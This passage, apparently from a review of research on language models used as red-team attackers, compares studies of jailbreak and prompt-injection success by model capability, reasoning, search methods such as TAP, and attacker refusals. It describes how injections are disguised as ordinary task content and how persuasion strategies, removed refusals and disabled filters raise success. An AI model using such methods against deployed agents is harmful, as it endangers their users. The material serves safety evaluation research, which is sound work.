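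Safety training could also produce much of the overall trend. The more capable targets tend to be newer, and their developers had seen more jailbreaks and had more reason to train against them. In that case, higher exam scores would go with better resistance without causing it. The study can't separate the effects of capability and safety training because, apart from removing the attackers' refusals, it compared models as their developers had made them. A better test would vary one of these in the targets while holding the other fixed.

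Closed models make this harder to sort out because the study uses them only as targets. They may have had different safety training from the open models, and companies can also put filters around models they sell as a service. Without closed attackers, the study provides little evidence about how well a very capable attacker does against an equally capable target. The 31% for equal scores comes from the fitted line, and applying it to today's best models is an extrapolation.

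The rates at the low end are also imprecise. With 50 goals, a 5% success rate means two or three successes, so a couple of wrong verdicts from the judge could double the rate or bring it close to zero. A pairing with no successes has no finite log-odds, so the slope of a line fitted to log-odds depends partly on how the researchers treat zeros.

Finally, two models with the same MMLU-Pro score can differ in how well they attack. Training a small model specifically to attack could make it much more dangerous without raising its score. The formula would still predict a large disadvantage for that model against any frontier target, so trained attackers are a hard test for the curve.

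### Newer models and a different attack

The study's models are now old, and several newer open-weight families have overtaken its attackers, so its percentages are a poor guide to how well a current model would withstand attack. The pattern could still hold, but the closest recent test of it covers prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used four of Google's Gemini models as attackers, from Gemini 3.6 Flash to the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon. The targets were the same four models and three open-weight models from China. In each of 100 scenarios, an agent works on a user's task, such as booking a tutoring session, and has access to unrelated tools, such as one that logs blood pressure. The attacker controls part of the last tool's output and tries to make the agent call one of the unrelated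 tools with particular values. A program checks whether the agent made that call.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a target follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action. Harmless goals should also give an attacker less reason to refuse, so the study gets around refusals without altering the models.

The attacker ran as 16 agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. The researchers switched off the safety classifiers and outside defences that normally protect Gemini. The table gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 150 attempts.

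| Target | 3.6 Flash attacking | 3.7 Flash attacking | 3.8 Flash attacking | 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
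| Mean | 58% | 58% | 61% | 77% |

The results fit the attacker half of the curve reasonably well. Gemini 4 Argon was the best attacker against every target, and it more than doubled the success rate against 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. The three Flash models performed similarly as attackers, so the improvement came in one jump rather than gradually. Small differences in the table mean little, because a separate analysis in the same paper found that 3.8 Flash succeeded against 3.6 Flash 83% of the time, while the table lists 89%.

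Capability predicts how well a target resists attack much less reliably than it predicts how well an attacker performs. The three open-weight models score highly on standard capability tests, yet even the weakest attacker succeeded against them in more than 90% of scenarios. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attacks far better than 3.6 Flash, the version before it, which looks more like the effect of a change in training than of a steady rise in capability.

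The four models that attacked themselves succeeded 83%, 18%, 27% and 13% of the time. The capability gap is zero in each case, so a single curve would predict the same success rate for all four. The overall level could easily differ from the 31% for jailbreaks, because the attack, goals and number of attempts are different. But all three were the same for the four models, so the spread between their rates has to come from something other than the capability gap.

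The row for Gemini 4 Argon does look as the curve would predict. None of the Flash attackers succeeded against it within 150 attempts. When attacking itself, Argon had a success rate of 13% within 150 attempts and 34% with the full budget of 320. Argon would have appeared immune to a tester who used only the Flash models.

The attackers' method mattered about as much as the choice of attacking model. Attackers normally started from a fixed list of strategies that had succeeded against an older Gemini. In one variation, they started with an empty list and added to it after each success, which raised Gemini 4 Argon's success rate against 3.8 Flash from 66% to 95%. When 3.8 Flash attacked itself, it succeeded in 9% of scenarios with a list that stayed empty and in 39% with one that started empty but could grow. Exam scores can't explain this difference, because the model was the same both times.

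Kurakin and colleagues also suggest ExploitBench scores as a different predictor of attack strength. ExploitBench tests how well a model finds and exploits flaws in software. Among the five attackers they compared, the models with higher scores were mostly the better attackers. But Kimi K3 did slightly better than GLM-5.3 against both targets in the comparison, although it scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54%.

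Five models are too few to settle whether social-science knowledge or security skill matters more, and both may reflect general capability. The researchers' reading of the attack records suggests that the attacks depended on more than persuasion. Argon was better at wording its injections to avoid suspicion and at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. Its agents also converged faster on promising approaches.

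*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a more general study by Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth, gives another reason to treat the target's training as a separate factor. It examined adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Giving the attacker more computing power steadily raised its success rate, even against models with this training, and attackers gained faster than defenders for every model in the study. But Howe and colleagues think that larger models with adversarial training might give defenders the advantage in the long run. If so, capability helps a target partly by making its safety training work better, and a capable model without that training would benefit much less. The open-weight targets in the Gemini experiment may be such models.

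Recent jailbreak figures on strong targets are hard to place on the curve. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models and counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges rated the reply harmful. Tree search, the approach TAP introduced, was the strongest method against all three, succeeding on 5% to 9% of attempts. Persuasion did almost as well against one of them, Fable 5.1.

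These rates are per attempt, while the curve counts the best of up to 25 attempts. If 5% of attempts succeed, 25 independent attempts at each goal could achieve anywhere from 5% of the goals, if the same ones succeed every time, to about 72%, if successes are spread evenly, so the same rate could come from a weak attacker or a strong one.

### Will human testers stop being useful?

Panfilov and colleagues forecast from the curve that human red-teamers may become ineffective as targets improve, because people don't become more capable from year to year the way models do. Suppose, for example, that a human tester is equivalent to an attacker with a fixed score of 0.90. Based on the median line, this tester would have a success rate of about 90% against a target at 0.62, 50% against a target at 0.85, and 11% against a target at 0.95.

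The weak step is giving a person an exam score at all. Someone could be an excellent red-teamer and do badly on questions about chemistry and law, or do well on them without knowing how to jailbreak a model. The curve describes how 22 language models behaved when they followed set methods for up to 25 attempts. People can spend weeks on a target, learn from one another, and invent new methods. They can also use attacker models themselves, and then their capability isn't fixed.

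The forecast also relies on the less certain half of the formula. If a target resists mainly because of its safety training, a higher exam score won't by itself stop a human tester from breaking it. Near the top of the scale, a few badly written exam questions could also change the prediction noticeably, because a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 widens the gap as much as one from 0.50 to about 0.68. Once models have answered nearly every question they can, their scores will stop rising even if the models keep improving.

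Some recent evidence supports the forecast. Kurakin and colleagues report that human red-teaming is close to saturation in the Gray Swan Arena, a public competition to write working prompt injections. Attacks from the arena succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these are transfer attacks, which people wrote for one model and testers then tried on another. The low success rate shows that the attacks are outdated, but the people who wrote them might still succeed if they worked on the new models directly.

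Expert judgement also still seems to help when attacking current models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared combinations of known jailbreak techniques chosen by experts with combinations found by random search. The experts' combinations had a higher average success rate against every model. The experts concentrated on a small set of techniques that worked, while the random search also included many that contributed nothing or made the attack worse.

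Random search is a weak baseline, though, and a capable attacker model would also learn which techniques to drop. The experts' advantage was usually largest where a model's safeguards were already weak against random search. For Grok and Gemini, the two most vulnerable models, both approaches succeeded in much the same subject areas, so the experts were exploiting known kinds of weakness more effectively rather than finding new ones. This gives some support to the worry about strong targets, which attackers may be able to break only by finding a new kind of weakness.

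A proper test of the forecast would have the same experienced people attack increasingly capable targets, with the same time and tools for each, alongside attacker models of known capability. It would also need targets of similar capability but different safety training. Without these, a fall in the human success rate could mean only that developers had fixed the faults people knew about, even if people could still find others.

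## Reasoning models used as supplied: four attackers compared

Panfilov and colleagues removed their attackers' refusals before comparing them. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used four reasoning models as their developers supplied them and relied on written instructions to make them attack. The four were DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which are open-weight, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, which are closed. The attackers could plan their messages in written reasoning that the targets never saw.

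### How the experiment worked

The researchers had Grok 3 generate 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven categories such as cybercrime, poison and weapons, and checked them by hand. Each attacker received a request in its instructions and then held a ten-turn conversation about it with each of nine targets. The target saw the whole conversation, as in Crescendo.

The experiment produced 25,200 replies. Three judge models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored each reply for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores. A 5 required guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

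The word "autonomous" in the paper's title means nobody helped the attacker during the conversation. But people supplied much of its method beforehand, in instructions that explained how to plan over several turns, how to respond to refusals and which kinds of persuasion to try. When the researchers replaced these instructions with a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker did not appear to succeed.

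The attackers mostly used the strategies they had been given. They flattered the target or built rapport in 85% of their messages, gave an educational or research pretext in 69%, and described a hypothetical situation in 66%. Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond the strategies supplied, so the models mainly chose among them and adapted them to the target's replies.

### What the four attackers achieved

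The main measure is the share of the 70 requests for which an attacker got a top-scoring reply from at least one target. The preprint of the same title by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gives the 95% intervals.

| Attacker | Access | Requests with a top score (95% interval) | Mean harm score per reply | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 90% (81–95%) | 1.85 | 1,236 |
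| Grok 3 Mini | Closed | 87% (77–93%) | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 71% (60–81%) | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | Open-weight | 13% (7–23%) | 0.55 | 2,003 |

DeepSeek-R1 beat Grok 3 Mini by only two requests, 63 to 61, which is too small a difference to call it the better attacker. The gap between Qwen3 and the others is far too large to be chance. The highest- and lowest-scoring attackers were both open-weight, so having open weights doesn't explain the ranking. General capability is also unlikely to explain a gap this large, since Qwen3 235B was one of the strongest open-weight models of its time.

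The paper's headline success rate is 97% (68 of the 70 requests). It counts a request as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded on it, which raises the rate. Each attacker's rate is also pooled, over nine targets, so one weak target can make an attacker look strong.

Results for individual targets varied much more. The following rates count a request if any of the four attackers got a top score from that target:

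| Target | Requests with a top score |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |

Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to only two of the 70 requests across all four attackers. It refused 50% of the messages it received, while DeepSeek-V3 refused 4%, so the 97% figure is of little use to a company choosing between these targets. But the attackers also succeeded against targets other than the weakest one. The highest scores in DeepSeek-R1's conversations averaged about 4 out of 5.

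The conversations clearly raised the harm scores. When the researchers sent the requests directly to the targets, the mean harm score stayed below 0.6 for every target. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest share of top scores, with three requests (4.3%). Each target replied only once per request in this control, compared with 40 times in the main experiment. But the temperature was zero, so repeating a request would mostly have produced the same answer. Extra attempts alone are therefore unlikely to explain a rise from 4% to 90%.

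### Stopping and persisting

Grok 3 Mini had the highest mean harm score, although DeepSeek-R1 reached the maximum score on slightly more requests. Grok 3 Mini's mean was higher because it kept asking for deeper explanations and practical examples after a success, so its harm scores stayed high or kept rising. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped asking for harmful information at that point. Sometimes it recognised that it had caused a jailbreak and withdrew on ethical grounds, and sometimes it began summarising the target's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and asked nothing more.

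Stopping early lowers an attacker's mean score but doesn't erase a top score it has already obtained. An attacker can still miss top scores by stopping after a partial answer, and Hagendorff and colleagues think this often happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the gap between Gemini's 71% and Grok's 87% may therefore reflect persistence rather than skill at persuasion. Gemini also received the fewest refusals, which is consistent with its making less demanding requests.

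Whether stopping is a fault depends on the tester's purpose and the scoring rule. One success is enough to show that a target can be broken, and every further turn costs money, but finding out how much harm the target would do requires an attacker that continues. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores only the last reply in a conversation, so an attacker that got its answer in the fifth turn and spent the remaining five summarising it would probably count as a failure.

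Feng and colleagues treat deciding when to stop as a separate skill that an attacker has to learn. Before training, their attacker tended to stop after refusals and continue after the target had complied. Continuing after compliance uses extra messages and can push the target back towards refusing.

Grok 3 Mini was the only attacker that had not peaked before the tenth turn, so extra turns might have helped it. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that longer conversations could raise success rates, but they report trying longer ones without improvement.

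### Why Qwen3 failed

Qwen3 235B often told the target what it was going to ask or explained its persuasive strategy, despite instructions not to. This let the target recognise the attack and refuse. Qwen3 also sometimes behaved as though its job was to prevent a jailbreak, and led the conversation back to safe subjects.

Models also lose their roles in ordinary conversations. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents, mostly about transactions. Agents abandoned their assigned role and copied their partner in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. The rate for advanced reasoning models was 32.8%, and more reasoning effort did not lower it. The problem appeared mainly after seven or more turns, and the jailbreak conversations are long enough to reach that point.

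*SPASM* (2026) suggests a possible cause. Chat models are trained on messages labelled as coming from a user or an assistant. If two models share one transcript, these labels can mark the partner's words as a model's own, and the model may then continue in the wrong role. This is a hypothesis, and Hagendorff and colleagues did not test whether it explains Qwen3's behaviour. Qwen3 may instead have picked up the target's cautious manner.

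The failure doesn't seem to be a general trait of the Qwen3 family. *ATTCK-R* tried several models as attackers and found that only the Qwen3 models took on the role consistently for every goal. It used three smaller versions, with up to 32 billion parameters, and a different set of instructions.

Giving all four attackers the same instruction is a serious weakness in the comparison. The researchers refined the instruction through extensive pretesting, and it may have suited some models better than others. Qwen3's 13% measures how well it attacked with this instruction, and a different one might have stopped it from revealing its plans. A fairer comparison of the models' potential would put equal effort into tuning the instruction for each attacker.

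The attacker's memory may matter as much as the wording. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave an attacker short notes on what it had tried and why it had failed, and removed the failed exchanges from the conversation that the target saw. With this method, Mistral Small succeeded on 36.7% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o within five runs, while the larger Mistral Large succeeded on at most 15.6% with any of three earlier methods. Tests that removed one part of the method at a time indicated that most of the gain came from the memory of failures. Qwen3's disclosures, by contrast, stayed in the conversation, where the target could read them in every later turn.

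*AMT-X* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as its attacker because the developer's service lets users switch off the content filters, which would otherwise block some of the attacker's messages.

### Did the attackers need to reason?

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates. They gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model that rarely refuses, and had it attack the nine targets on ten of the requests. Its mean harm score was 0.89, and only four of the 900 replies got a top score.

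DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so R1's higher mean score (1.85, against 0.89 for V3) is reasonable evidence that training a model to reason makes it a better attacker. But Qwen3 235B, which is also a reasoning model, had a lower mean than V3. V3's four top-scoring replies must have come from between one and four of the ten requests, so it would score between 10% and 40% on the measure in the attackers' table, which could put it well above Qwen3. One non-reasoning model and ten requests are too few to show that reasoning is essential.

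### How far the scores can be trusted

The three judges agreed only moderately on exact scores, with an average kappa of 0.52. Their agreement was higher on the intraclass correlation, which gives credit for near misses, with an average of 0.88. The three researchers also scored 100 random replies, and their average scores correlated strongly with the judges' (0.93).

The kappa figure is more relevant to the attackers' success rates, which depend on the distinction between a 4 and a 5. The researchers' check provides little evidence about that distinction. Only about 2% to 8% of replies got a top score, depending on the category, so a random hundred probably contained only a few.

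Random errors by the judges can't explain the ranking, though. Each attacker's conversations produced 6,300 replies, so Qwen3 had as many chances as the others to receive a 5 by mistake, yet it got a 5 on only nine requests. Judges are more likely to make this mistake when a reply nearly deserves a 5, and Qwen3 had few such replies, but this could hardly explain a gap of more than 50 requests.

The exact percentages are less certain. When the researchers rescored the Gemini 2.5 Flash conversations on another study's more lenient scale, the share of replies with a top score rose from 3.1% to 5.7%. Comparisons between targets also depend on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), the HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable to GCG than Llama 3, but OpenAI's moderation model rated it as less vulnerable.

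### The claim of alignment regression

Hagendorff and colleagues call their findings an "alignment regression". They argue that as models become better at reasoning, the models also become better at bypassing other models' safeguards, so each new generation could make earlier models less safe. They contrast this with the expectation that more capable models will be easier to align.

A capable model could be easy for its developer to align and still be effective when an attacker uses it against other models. A conversation doesn't change the target's parameters, so it is misleading to say that attackers "erode" its safeguards. The same training gives less protection as attackers improve.

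The experiment shows that some reasoning models from the first half of 2025 could jailbreak many models of the same period when given good instructions. It doesn't measure change over time, because all four attackers date from that period and the study didn't compare successive versions of any of them. The claim about successive generations is therefore a forecast, although the paper describes the regression as something it documents.

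Later work supports part of the forecast. Gemini 4 Argon, the most capable of the four Gemini models that Kurakin and colleagues compared, was also the best attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attacks by a model OpenAI trained for the purpose succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. But Argon was also by far the hardest target. Better attackers can make old models less safe while new models become safer, so the overall effect depends on how long people keep using the old ones.

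Newer models are not always safer, either. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the study of three Anthropic models discussed earlier, combined the results of tree search and persuasion. Attacks succeeded on 5.8% of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against the newer Fable 5.1.

Some of the increase may be due to the attacker, because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer Qwen model that had its refusals removed. That would fit the forecast. But success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1, which a stronger attacker can't explain. Changes in the target's training seem to have made it safer in some areas and less safe in others.

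Reasoning can also make a target harder to attack. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, which tested 15 closed models, reports that multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 45 percentage points less often with reasoning switched on. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three safest were all reasoning models. But the effect can be small. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a fixed attacker tried prompt injections on GPT-5.6-Terra at three levels of reasoning effort. The attacker's success rate within ten attempts fell only from 48.4% at low effort to 43.6% at high effort.

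*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. Standard models became easier to attack when the researchers made them simulate deep reasoning. This finding concerns a model's own safeguards, so it is separate from the claim of alignment regression. Making a standard model reason at length may also have different effects from training a model to reason safely.

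Existing models can sometimes be better protected without retraining. Hagendorff and colleagues added a reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if any earlier message had sought or escalated harmful behaviour. In a test on ten requests, this cut DeepSeek-R1's mean harm score from 1.84 to 0.86. They did not measure how many harmless requests the reminder would make the target refuse, and they did not give the attacker a chance to adapt to it.

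They also want developers to train models not to act as jailbreak attackers. DeepSeek-R1 already showed some reluctance to do so, but it often stopped only after the target had given the harmful answer. A model that refused at the start would be less useful to criminals, but also to people who test other models for safety.

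## Commercial models that may refuse: GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr of ETH Zurich had two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, write indirect prompt injections under the same conditions. Panfilov and colleagues could remove refusals from their attacker models because they had the parameters. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that to GPT-5, so the ETH results reflect both the models' skill at writing attacks and any refusals to write them.

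### Adapting tree search to agents

The tests ran in AgentDojo, which simulates four settings for an agent: a bank account, a travel booking service, the messaging app Slack, and an office account with email, files and a calendar. From each setting, the researchers picked five tasks that a user might give the agent and four actions that an attacker might want from it, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Pairing every task with every action gave 20 pairs per setting and 80 in total. The attacker's text went into content that the agent would read while doing the user's task, and a program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's action.

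The researchers adapted TAP, a branching search that Mehrotra and colleagues invented for jailbreaks, to write the injections. The attacker wrote three first drafts, then three variations of each surviving draft, for up to five rounds. After each attempt, it received the agent's reply, a list of the tools the agent had called, and a score from 1 to 10.

GPT-5-mini was the judge in every experiment, whichever model was the attacker. It read only the agent's first response and rated how strongly the agent seemed to intend to follow the injected instruction. The search can use this rating to separate attacks that almost worked from those that failed completely, which it can't do with the yes-or-no program check.

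Each attacker wrote two kinds of injection. For a single-task injection, it received the user's request and the contents of the agent's environment, including file names and addresses, and wrote for that case alone. For a universal injection, it wrote a reusable opening and closing that could go around any goal, without seeing the user's request. It practised writing universal injections on 18 task pairs from three of the settings. The researchers then tested these injections on all 80 pairs, including the 20 from the travel setting, which they had kept out of the practice set.

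They repeated every search four times and tried each resulting injection six times, because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. The attack success rate is the average over all these trials.

### What the stronger attacker added

| Target | Type of injection | GPT-5-mini attacking | GPT-5 attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Single-task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Universal | 10.7% | 45.2% |
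| GPT-5 | Single-task | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | Universal | 0.4% | 4.7% |

GPT-5 was a moderately better attacker than GPT-5-mini when writing injections for a single task. With universal injections, it succeeded about four times as often as GPT-5-mini against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and about twelve times as often against GPT-5 itself.

A universal injection has to work whatever the user asked for, so it can't mention a particular file or present the attacker's action as part of a particular job. It also has to suit different tools and goals. The feedback is less helpful too, because the attacker sees only an average score and success rate over the 18 practice pairs and has to work out what the failures had in common.

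Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini settled on solutions that worked for individual tasks but didn't carry over to others. Against Qwen3-4B, GPT-5's solutions worked nearly as well in the travel setting, which GPT-5 hadn't practised on, as in the settings it had. When the target was GPT-5, its solutions worked on new combinations of tasks within the practised settings but never in the travel setting.

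A weak attacker could therefore lead a tester to badly underestimate the risk. Someone who tested GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini's universal injections would see a success rate of 0.4% and might conclude that the target was practically immune. GPT-5's own universal injections averaged only 4.7%, but at least one attempt succeeded on 30% of the task pairs. Its single-task injections had almost the same average rate against this target but succeeded at least once on only about 14% of the pairs, so they worked on fewer tasks but more reliably.

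The low rates of 2.8% and 4.5% correspond to about 54 and 86 successes in 1,920 trials each. The 86 came from about 11 task pairs, so a different choice of tasks could easily change the gap between the two rates. The universal results come from four searches for each attacker and target. Luck is unlikely to explain a difference as wide as 10.7% to 45.2%, but four searches are too few to put much weight on the exact ratios.

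Text that simply claimed authority over the agent often worked against Qwen3-4B on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such text and continued with the user's task, or asked the user for more details. The injections that succeeded against GPT-5 looked like ordinary content for the task or made the attacker's action seem necessary to finish it. An attacker needs a good grasp of what the agent is doing to write such an injection, which may be why a strong target requires a strong attacker.

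### A judge that approved almost everything

The judge that guided the search never missed a real success, but many of the attacks it marked as successful had failed. Measured against the program check, its precision was 52% for attacks on Qwen3-4B and 29% for attacks on GPT-5, and its overall accuracy was 53% and 86%, respectively.

These figures imply that the judge approved about 98% of the injections against Qwen3-4B and about 20% of those against GPT-5. Its approval was therefore almost uninformative for Qwen3-4B. One likely reason is that the judge read only the agent's first response, and a small agent can write that it will send an email but then fail to call the email tool correctly.

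These errors probably lowered the reported success rates. The search stops once the average score passes a threshold, so a false success can end it with an injection that doesn't work, before later rounds produce a better one. Hofer and colleagues think a better calibrated judge could make the attacks substantially more effective. The errors did not inflate the reported rates, because the program made the final count.

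The errors also limit the comparison of attackers. Searches against Qwen3-4B often ended after one or two drafts, so the single-task result on that target mostly compares first drafts. It is little evidence of how well either model learns from its failures, which is the main point of a search like TAP.

### Doing without an attacker model

A tester who can't get a capable model to cooperate might instead use GCG, a gradient-based search for adversarial strings. GCG needs the target's parameters, but a tester can run it on an open-weight model and send the resulting strings to a closed one. In this study, strings transferred this way mostly failed.

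Attack strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, reused unchanged, succeeded in 22% to 36% of trials against three larger Qwen models, but in fewer than 2% against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, single-task strings succeeded in 1.9% of trials and universal ones in 7.7%. All the strings came from one small model, and optimising them on several models at once might help them transfer.

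GCG also did worse than GPT-5 on Qwen3-4B itself, where its universal injections succeeded in about 24% of trials, compared with 45% for GPT-5. GPT-5-mini succeeded in only 10.7%, so a test with GPT-5-mini as the only language-model attacker would have made GCG look like the better method for universal injections. Comparisons between language-model attacks and other kinds depend on which model does the attacking, and papers that test only one attacker can't show how much.

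### Three ways to refuse

The attackers refused in three ways. Sometimes the model declined in ordinary prose instead of the required output format, so the search program received an empty injection. Sometimes it kept to the format but put a polite refusal in place of the attack. Sometimes it wrote a complete injection that warned the target not to trust it.

An empty injection is easy for a program to detect. A refusal in the correct format is harder to detect, because the program passes it to the agent like any other injection. The agent finds nothing in it to act on and continues with the user's task. A warning is the hardest to detect, because it looks like an attack and may contain the attacker's actual goal. Qwen3 235B produced something similar in the jailbreak study by Hagendorff and colleagues, where its messages to targets included its plan.

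With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of searches initially ended in an empty injection or a written refusal. Hofer and colleagues reduced this to about 23% by changing the attacker's instructions and the scoring. Empty injections fell from 37% to 2%, but written refusals rose from 10% to 21%, so some of the improvement may only have been a shift from empty injections to written refusals. That shift still helps, because a search can continue from a well-formatted refusal but stalls when it can't parse the output. The researchers made both changes together, so the result doesn't show which one helped more.

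The totals of 47% and 23% add together empty injections and written refusals. Warnings apparently count as ordinary failed attacks. If so, the true share of uncooperative output was higher.

GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5-mini, which the researchers attribute to its greater ability to follow complex instructions. GPT-5 may therefore be the more successful attacker partly because it refuses less. If 23% of GPT-5-mini's single-task searches against Qwen3-4B had produced only refusals, its success rate on the rest would be 36.6/0.77, or about 48%, higher than GPT-5's 44.6%. The real share was probably smaller, because the 23% covers only searches that found no apparent success, and the judge approved nearly every attack on that target. Even a modest number of refusals would account for a good part of the eight-point gap.

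Refusals are less likely to explain the universal results. The same correction raises GPT-5-mini's 10.7% to only about 14%, far below GPT-5's 45.2%. However, a refusal can affect these results more, because losing one search removes a quarter of the data. If three of GPT-5-mini's four searches had produced nothing usable and the fourth had scored 43%, the average would also have been about 10.7%. Separate results for each search would show whether this happened.

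### Refusal rates in other studies

The table sets these figures beside two other studies.

| Attacker | What the rate counts | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Requests to write an attack, in early trials | About 85% |
| GPT-5-mini, before the changes | Searches ending in an empty injection or written refusal | About 47% |
| GPT-5-mini, after the changes | The same | About 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attempts to rewrite a request during training | 25.3% |
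| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | The same | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5, three sizes | The same | 0.04–0.11% |

These refusal rates are only roughly comparable. A search with GPT-5-mini could make many attempts before ending in a refusal, so the model's refusal rate per attempt may have been quite different. The instructions also differed, and the ETH results show that instructions can greatly affect how often a model refuses.

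The GPT-4 figure comes from *ADVERSA*, for which Owiredu-Ashley trained Llama 3.1 70B on 10,724 examples of attacks to make an attacker that would refuse less. This attacker jailbroke its targets in four of 15 conversations, three times with its first message. Fifteen conversations are far too few to rank the targets, but the project is useful for understanding how attackers fail.

All three of the trained attacker's refusals came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the wording of Gemini's refusals may have reactivated what remained of the attacker's safety training. If so, an attacker's refusal rate depends on its target, and a cautious target's measured risk could be lower partly because it makes the attacker more cautious.

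The refusals probably had little effect on Gemini's result. The paper describes them as three of ten possible attack turns, but five conversations of up to ten rounds allow 50 turns. Gemini's conversations averaged 8.2 rounds, or 41 in total, so the refusals took up about 7% of the rounds.

The trained attacker also had a problem that counting refusals would miss. In early runs of 30 rounds, it gradually abandoned its goal after about 15 rounds and began to copy the target's friendly tone, thanking the target for its insights. Its training data consisted of single messages, with no examples of keeping to a goal while the target was being helpful. Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations to ten rounds and told the attacker not to copy the target. In long conversations, it is worth checking that the later messages are still attacks.

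The Llama and Qwen figures come from a different kind of experiment. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used self-play, in which one model is trained as attacker and defender against itself at the same time. As attacker, the model rewrote a plain request to make it harder to handle correctly, and as defender it answered the rewritten request. Another model then checked 3,000 to 5,000 rewrites from each trained model for refusals.

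Llama 3.1 8B refused 1,144 times in 4,527 attempts, while none of the Qwen2.5 models refused more than five times. Llama sometimes refused even harmless requests, including a question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge. Refusing a harmful request should have lowered the attacker's reward, since a refusal neither keeps the request's meaning nor elicits a harmful answer, but Llama still refused after training.

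Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's known tendency to refuse too much, which can carry over to the attacker because both roles share the same parameters. Results from the version of Llama with refusals removed give this explanation some support. Self-play raised its rate of safe responses on one set of harmful prompts from 1.4% to 85%, but afterwards it also refused 7.2% of its attack-writing tasks. Learning to refuse as a defender had probably made it refuse as an attacker. The Qwen models became safer defenders without this side effect, so the starting model also matters.

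Attacker refusals did little harm in that study because the goal was to produce a safer defender, and Llama became safer despite the refusals. Refusals matter much more when the goal is to measure how well a model attacks or how well a target resists.

### Reporting two success rates

Let $r$ be the share of goals that an attacker refuses and $q$ its success rate on the goals it attempts. If refusals count as failed attacks, its overall success rate is

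$$(1-r)\,q.$$

If a capable model refuses 85% of goals, as GPT-4 did in the early *ADVERSA* trials, and succeeds on 80% of the rest, its overall success rate is 0.15 × 0.80, or 12%. Even if it succeeded on every goal it attempted, its rate would be only 15%. A much weaker model that never refuses and succeeds on 20% of goals would rank above it.

Retrying helps more if the model refuses at random than if it always refuses the same goals. If refusals are random, each attempt by the capable model has a 12% chance of success, and ten independent attempts per goal would raise its success rate to about 72%. If it always refuses the same 85% of goals, its success rate cannot exceed 15%, however many attempts it gets. A tester has to record refusals for each goal to distinguish these cases.

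Testers should therefore report the refusal rate and both success rates, here 12% and 80%. The higher success rate matters because someone may persuade the model to cooperate, and *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) found that closed models that did cooperate were strong attackers.

A program can count the attacker's empty outputs, but detecting written refusals requires a classifier or a model judge. The surest way to find injections that warn the target is to read a sample of the attacks. Refusals should also be counted separately for each target, because the target's replies may affect how often the attacker refuses.

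### Who may use a commercial model to attack

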